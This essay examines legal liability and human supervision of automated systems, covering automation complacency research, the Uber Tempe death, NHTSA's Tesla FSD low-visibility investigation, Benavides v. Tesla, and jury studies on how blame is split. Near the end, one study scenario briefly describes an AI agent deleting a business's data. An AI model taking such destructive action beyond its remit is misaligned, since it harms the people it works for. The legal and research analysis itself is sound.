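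The sign might still lower her damages. In England and most American states, a court can reduce damages for the claimant's own carelessness, and stepping out without looking is more careless after a warning. But the reduction should depend on what an ordinary careful pedestrian does at a crossing. If she had the right of way and looked, the sign should make no difference.

### How well people supervise machines

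People tend to watch a system less closely when it usually works, which psychologists call automation complacency. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), volunteers flew a simulated aircraft while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. They caught 82% of the system's failures when its reliability kept changing, but only 33% when its reliability stayed constant. The effect disappeared when watching the gauges was their only task, so a shuttle attendant who also checks tickets is likely to be a much worse supervisor than one who only watches the road.

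Experts can also be misled by wrong AI suggestions. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. The radiologists knew they were in an experiment and had no patient waiting, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a clinic.

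Human supervision can nevertheless work well. In a Swedish trial of about 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues (2023) compared ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, with screening in which an AI selected the scans that needed two readers and marked suspicious areas. With the AI, radiologists detected about 20% more cancers and did 44% fewer readings. The task suited supervision because the radiologists had time to study a still image and the AI directed their attention to the difficult cases. A shuttle attendant has only a few seconds to react and gets no guidance from the system when its cameras detect nothing on the road.

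A company that multiplies the two miss rates will therefore overestimate its safety. If the cameras miss 20% of people in low sun and an alert attendant misses 5%, the company might expect both to miss only 1%. But if the attendant catches only a third of the cameras' misses, as Parasuraman's participants did with automation of constant reliability, both will miss about 13%.

In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The safety operator was looking at a phone. American accident investigators mainly blamed the operator's inattention, but also found that Uber had done too little about automation complacency. The company had cut the crew from two operators to one, and it rarely reviewed the video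 it recorded of them. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in that position a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they hardly controlled. Human supervision can fail, and the deployer can measure how often it does. Airports do this by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and recording whether the screener notices. A hospital could similarly insert old scans with confirmed tumours that its model had missed. The shuttle company could drive a shuttle at a dummy on a closed road with detection switched off and record how often the attendant stops it in time.

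### Tesla and low visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes while a driver watches. Since mid-2021, the company has been moving its cars from cameras and radar to cameras alone. To compensate, it added software meant to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver, so that a loss of signal does not degrade the system's performance undetected.

According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), the agency opened an investigation that October after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and dust. One of the cars had killed a pedestrian. By March 2026 the count had risen to nine crashes, still with one death. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the first stage, reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, Tesla's FSD either failed to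 detect common conditions that impaired its view or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's responses revealed other crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began work on an update to the warning software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time. NHTSA thinks the number of crashes could be higher than nine, because limitations in Tesla's internal data kept the company from identifying them consistently.

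NHTSA then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which examines a suspected defect in more depth. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent on 2 July, the agency demanded everything connected with "Radar Saves Us", a document Tesla had already handed over. The agency thinks the document bears on what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. If it records engineers finding that radar tracked cars the cameras lost in glare, it would be evidence of both actual knowledge and a feasible alternative. The title alone proves neither, and the document could be about something narrower.

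Other requests in the letter correspond closely to the conditions for a useful warning:

- **Distance:** how far away the system can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare, compared with clear conditions.
- **Time:** how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility, and how long after that it alerts the driver.
- **Prominence:** why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime.
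- **Consistency:** whether Tesla's public statements match what the system can do.

A quieter alert may be justified, since drivers learn to ignore alarms that sound too often. NHTSA lists fifteen public statements that are harder to reconcile with a warning, including a Tesla post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". When somebody wrote that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied that it "can operate in all conditions". American courts have held that promotion can cancel out a printed warning. In *Stevens v. Parke, Davis & Co.* (1973), the Supreme Court of California upheld a verdict against a drug maker whose sales campaign had led doctors to discount the dangers on the label.

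Tesla had until 12 August to answer. NHTSA has not found a defect or ordered a recall, and the investigation now covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

### The case for cameras alone

Musk's main argument for dropping radar is that two kinds of sensor can give conflicting readings. If radar detects an obstacle and the cameras do not, the software must select which reading to use. Relying on radar too readily makes a car brake for bridges and road signs, and a following car may then hit it. Musk has said that Tesla turned its radars off to make the cars safer. He also argues that people drive using their eyes, so cameras with good enough software should be able to do the same.

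To deal with glare, Tesla uses a technique it calls direct photon counting, in which the software works from the camera sensor's raw data instead of a processed picture. The company told investors in April 2025 that this eliminates the degradation glare causes. When NHTSA closed the first stage of its investigation nearly a year later, it did not know when Tesla had introduced the technique or which cars had it.

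The argument about disagreement is reasonable, and radar does not solve every problem. At least one of the cars that failed to slow for reflective strips in Kidd and Spivey's tests had radar. But a second sensor can be useful without controlling the brakes. It could trigger an earlier warning or a lower speed when the camera image goes white, and a false alarm would then do much less harm. Musk said in 2015 that radar could "see through fog, rain, snow, and dust". A Chinese summary of Electrek's reporting, 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), reports that Musk later conceded in private messages that high-resolution radar with cameras would beat cameras alone, but maintained that no adequate radar existed. That would be a feasibility defence, which weakens as better radars come onto the market.

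### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The leading American verdict on supervised driving concerns Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler system. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S home to Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. His foot was on the accelerator, which had raised the speed to 62 mph. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a stop sign at a T-junction and struck a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe hit the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

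According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it neither warned McGee about them nor braked. The failure was therefore not a perceptual blind spot in the strict sense. Autopilot shut itself off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before the collision, when the car, at the speed it was travelling, was about 46 metres from the Tahoe. If that alert had been the first sign of trouble, even the attentive model driver in Regulation 157 would have hit the Tahoe at more than 50 mph.

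McGee received many general warnings. The owner's manual restricted Autopilot's steering to highways and limited-access roads, and the car displayed a message to keep his hands on the wheel each time he used it. He later accepted that watching the road was his job, but he also testified that he thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle. In three months of ownership he had 23 "strikeouts", which disable Autopilot when a driver ignores repeated alerts. He often restored it by shifting into park and back into drive. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

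That record matters for any deployer that relies on supervision. Tesla had documented that Autopilot needs an attentive driver, and the strikeouts showed that this driver was often inattentive. If the shuttle company's logs showed an attendant missing prompts every morning, the company could no longer treat that attendant as an adequate precaution against glare.

The claimants argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate and that the design was defective because Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads, monitored their attention poorly and did not make the car brake for hazards outside its lane. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that this was the first such case in which the victim was a third party. In an earlier trial, the jury cleared Tesla after hearing that the driver had been drinking.

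In August 2025 the jury put 33% of the fault on Tesla and the rest on McGee, who had already settled. It valued the compensatory damages at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. Another $200 million in punitive damages brought Tesla's total to $243 million. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal reported.

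### The arguments on appeal

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists Tesla's appeal to the Eleventh Circuit as pending. Tesla (2025) argued in its post-trial motion that McGee alone caused the crash and that no car in 2019 would have prevented it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) supports Tesla and adds that the three missing features were not industry custom, and that automatic braking for objects outside the lane could have made cars brake for nonexistent threats.

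Florida law judges a design by the state of the art at the time of manufacture. Since 2017, Cadillac had sold a car whose driver-assistance system worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to check that the driver was watching the road. Tesla's software already distinguished between kinds of road, because it capped the cruise-control speed at 45 mph off the highway. Restricting Autopilot to suitable roads was therefore probably feasible, which weakens the argument about custom. The claim about braking for a vehicle outside the lane at 62 mph is much harder to support.

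The Chamber of Commerce contends that nobody needs a warning that running a stop sign while searching for a phone is dangerous. It also fears that more warnings would lead drivers to ignore all of them. The first point answers a slightly different complaint. Everyone knows that looking away is dangerous in an ordinary car, but a driver may not know which hazards a self-steering car will fail to respond to, and McGee apparently got that wrong.

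The brief's best argument is that the claimants' theory discourages driver assistance. They said only a car with Autopilot must have these features, so Tesla could have reduced its exposure by selling a car with no driver assistance at all. The reply is that Autopilot may itself make drivers less attentive, and if it does, the company that supplies it should have to counter that effect. NHTSA had concluded that Autopilot's abilities and name encouraged drivers to trust it, while its controls did not do enough to keep them attentive.

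Causation is the claimants' weakest point. One of their experts, Mary Cummings, thought McGee had become complacent, but accepted that McGee might have been just as distracted without Autopilot. Other drivers run that stop sign in ordinary cars. The jury had to infer from McGee's habits and beliefs that a stricter system would have made a difference, an inference the appeal court could find too speculative.

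The punitive award looks more vulnerable than the finding of liability. For punitive damages, Florida requires recklessness close to that of manslaughter, and in *Tesla, Inc. v. Banner* (2025) a state appeal court refused to allow them against Tesla on similar facts, partly because Tesla had warned drivers repeatedly. The state also caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. Bloom applied the cap to the full $129 million in compensatory damages, which permits $387 million. The Chamber of Commerce and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want it applied only to Tesla's share, which permits about $128 million. The Chamber cites a 2023 Florida Supreme Court decision that did so. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects to any punitive damages because the jury found the driver primarily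 responsible.

The claimants' lawyer, Brett Schreiber, said in CBT News' *Tesla appeals $242.5M wrongful death verdict over Autopilot crash* that the case condemned Tesla's "reckless and unsafe deployment of its system", not autonomous vehicles in general. Electrek, which is critical of Tesla, reports that Bloom sanctioned the company in October 2025 for deliberate violations after a researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had told the claimants did not exist.

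### Radiologists who disagree with an AI

In medicine, the human supervisor is a professional whom the patient can sue. *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025) tested how an AI's findings affect whether people hold a radiologist liable. About 1,300 American adults read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. The researchers varied what the AI had reported and whether participants learned its error rate. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

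| What participants read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| The AI missed it too, with its rate of missed findings | 34% | 56% |
| The AI found it | 73% | 79% |
| The AI found it, with its rate of false alarms | 49% | 73% |

A radiologist who overrode a correct AI fared much worse with the participants than one who had no AI. Agreeing with a mistaken AI gave little protection, since the differences between the first two rows are small enough to be chance. Information about the AI's errors helped the radiologist, clearly in the brain bleed case and less certainly in the cancer case. The participants read only short descriptions, whereas real jurors would hear experts and deliberate.

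Together with the mammography experiment, these results point to two risks for radiologists. A wrong AI suggestion can mislead them, and rejecting a correct one exposes them to liability. They can protect themselves by reporting whatever the AI flags, but this leads to more follow-up scans and biopsies for healthy patients. A hospital can relieve some of that pressure by measuring its model's false alarms. A radiologist who knows that half the alerts of a certain kind are false has a reason to dismiss one and evidence to defend that decision.

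### Doctor, hospital and developer

Who pays for a missed tumour depends largely on how far information about the model's weakness was passed on, as with the detector discussed earlier, which does badly on patients who have had lung surgery.

| What happened | Who is most exposed |
|---|---|
| The developer knew and told nobody | Developer |
| The developer told the hospital, which did not tell its radiologists | Hospital |
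| The hospital told its radiologists but left them no time to read the scans properly | Hospital |
| A radiologist knew, had time, and accepted a clear result without looking | Radiologist, and usually the hospital as employer |

American law usually lets a maker of drugs or medical devices meet its duty to warn patients by warning the doctor, who is supposed to pass on what the patient needs to know. This "learned intermediary" rule makes sense only if the doctor can use the warning. A developer that publishes an overall miss rate of 7.5% but leaves out the 30% rate for surgical patients has not told the radiologist when to distrust a negative result, and should not be able to rely on the rule.

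In England, an NHS patient normally sues the hospital trust, whose duty is non-delegable, and the trust can then seek a contribution from the developer. In the United States, radiologists often work as independent contractors, so a patient may have to sue the doctor, the hospital and the developer separately, and each will have reason to blame the others. Federal law also blocks some state-law claims over devices that have passed the regulator's fullest review, though most AI imaging tools have reached the market by a quicker route.

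### Where jurors put the machine's share of the blame

Jurors may also want to blame the AI, which has no money and cannot be a defendant. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, studied what happens to that blame in an experiment with 199 Americans. Each participant read two of four cases about generative AI, such as a cloned voice in a fake kidnapping or an AI agent that deleted a business's data. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

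In the first round, 36% of participants who passed the attention checks blamed the AI in at least one case. When the AI was removed, at least some of its share of the blame went to the victim or the user in 73% of the responses that had blamed it, although one might expect the company to take the whole share, as an employer does for an employee. Part of this shift is arithmetic, because removing one party raises every other party's percentage. After allowing for that, the victim or the user still received a disproportionate share in 27% of the responses.

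One participant's answers show what this can cost. The participant first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. With the AI removed, the company's share fell to 30%, while the victim's rose to 25% and the user's to 45%. With damages of $100,000 and each party paying only for its own share, the company would have owed the victim $55,000 if it had absorbed the AI's 15%. Under the participant's second answer, it would owe $30,000, and the victim would have to try to collect another $45,000 from the user.

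Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for those who carelessly deploy or use generative AI, which would let the victim collect the whole $75,000 from the company. Jurors seem unlikely to abuse this rule. When participants learned how the law would convert their percentages into money, only 3.9% of responses crossed a threshold that changed who could recover what, compared with 2.3% in the control group. The proposal would not help where the blame shifts to the victim alone, as it did in about a quarter of the responses that blamed the AI.

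The percentages may not apply to a pedestrian whom a camera failed to detect, because these cases involved chatbots and software agents, and the researchers wrote several so that the victim shared the fault. But *Benavides* shows how much the division of fault can matter to a bystander. The driver was responsible for two-thirds of the compensatory damages, which Tesla did not have to pay. The shuttle company would have to pay the share of damages assigned to an attendant it employed. If a separate firm supplied the attendants, the company would argue that their share of the fault belonged to that firm, and the woman's compensation could then depend on whether the firm was insured.
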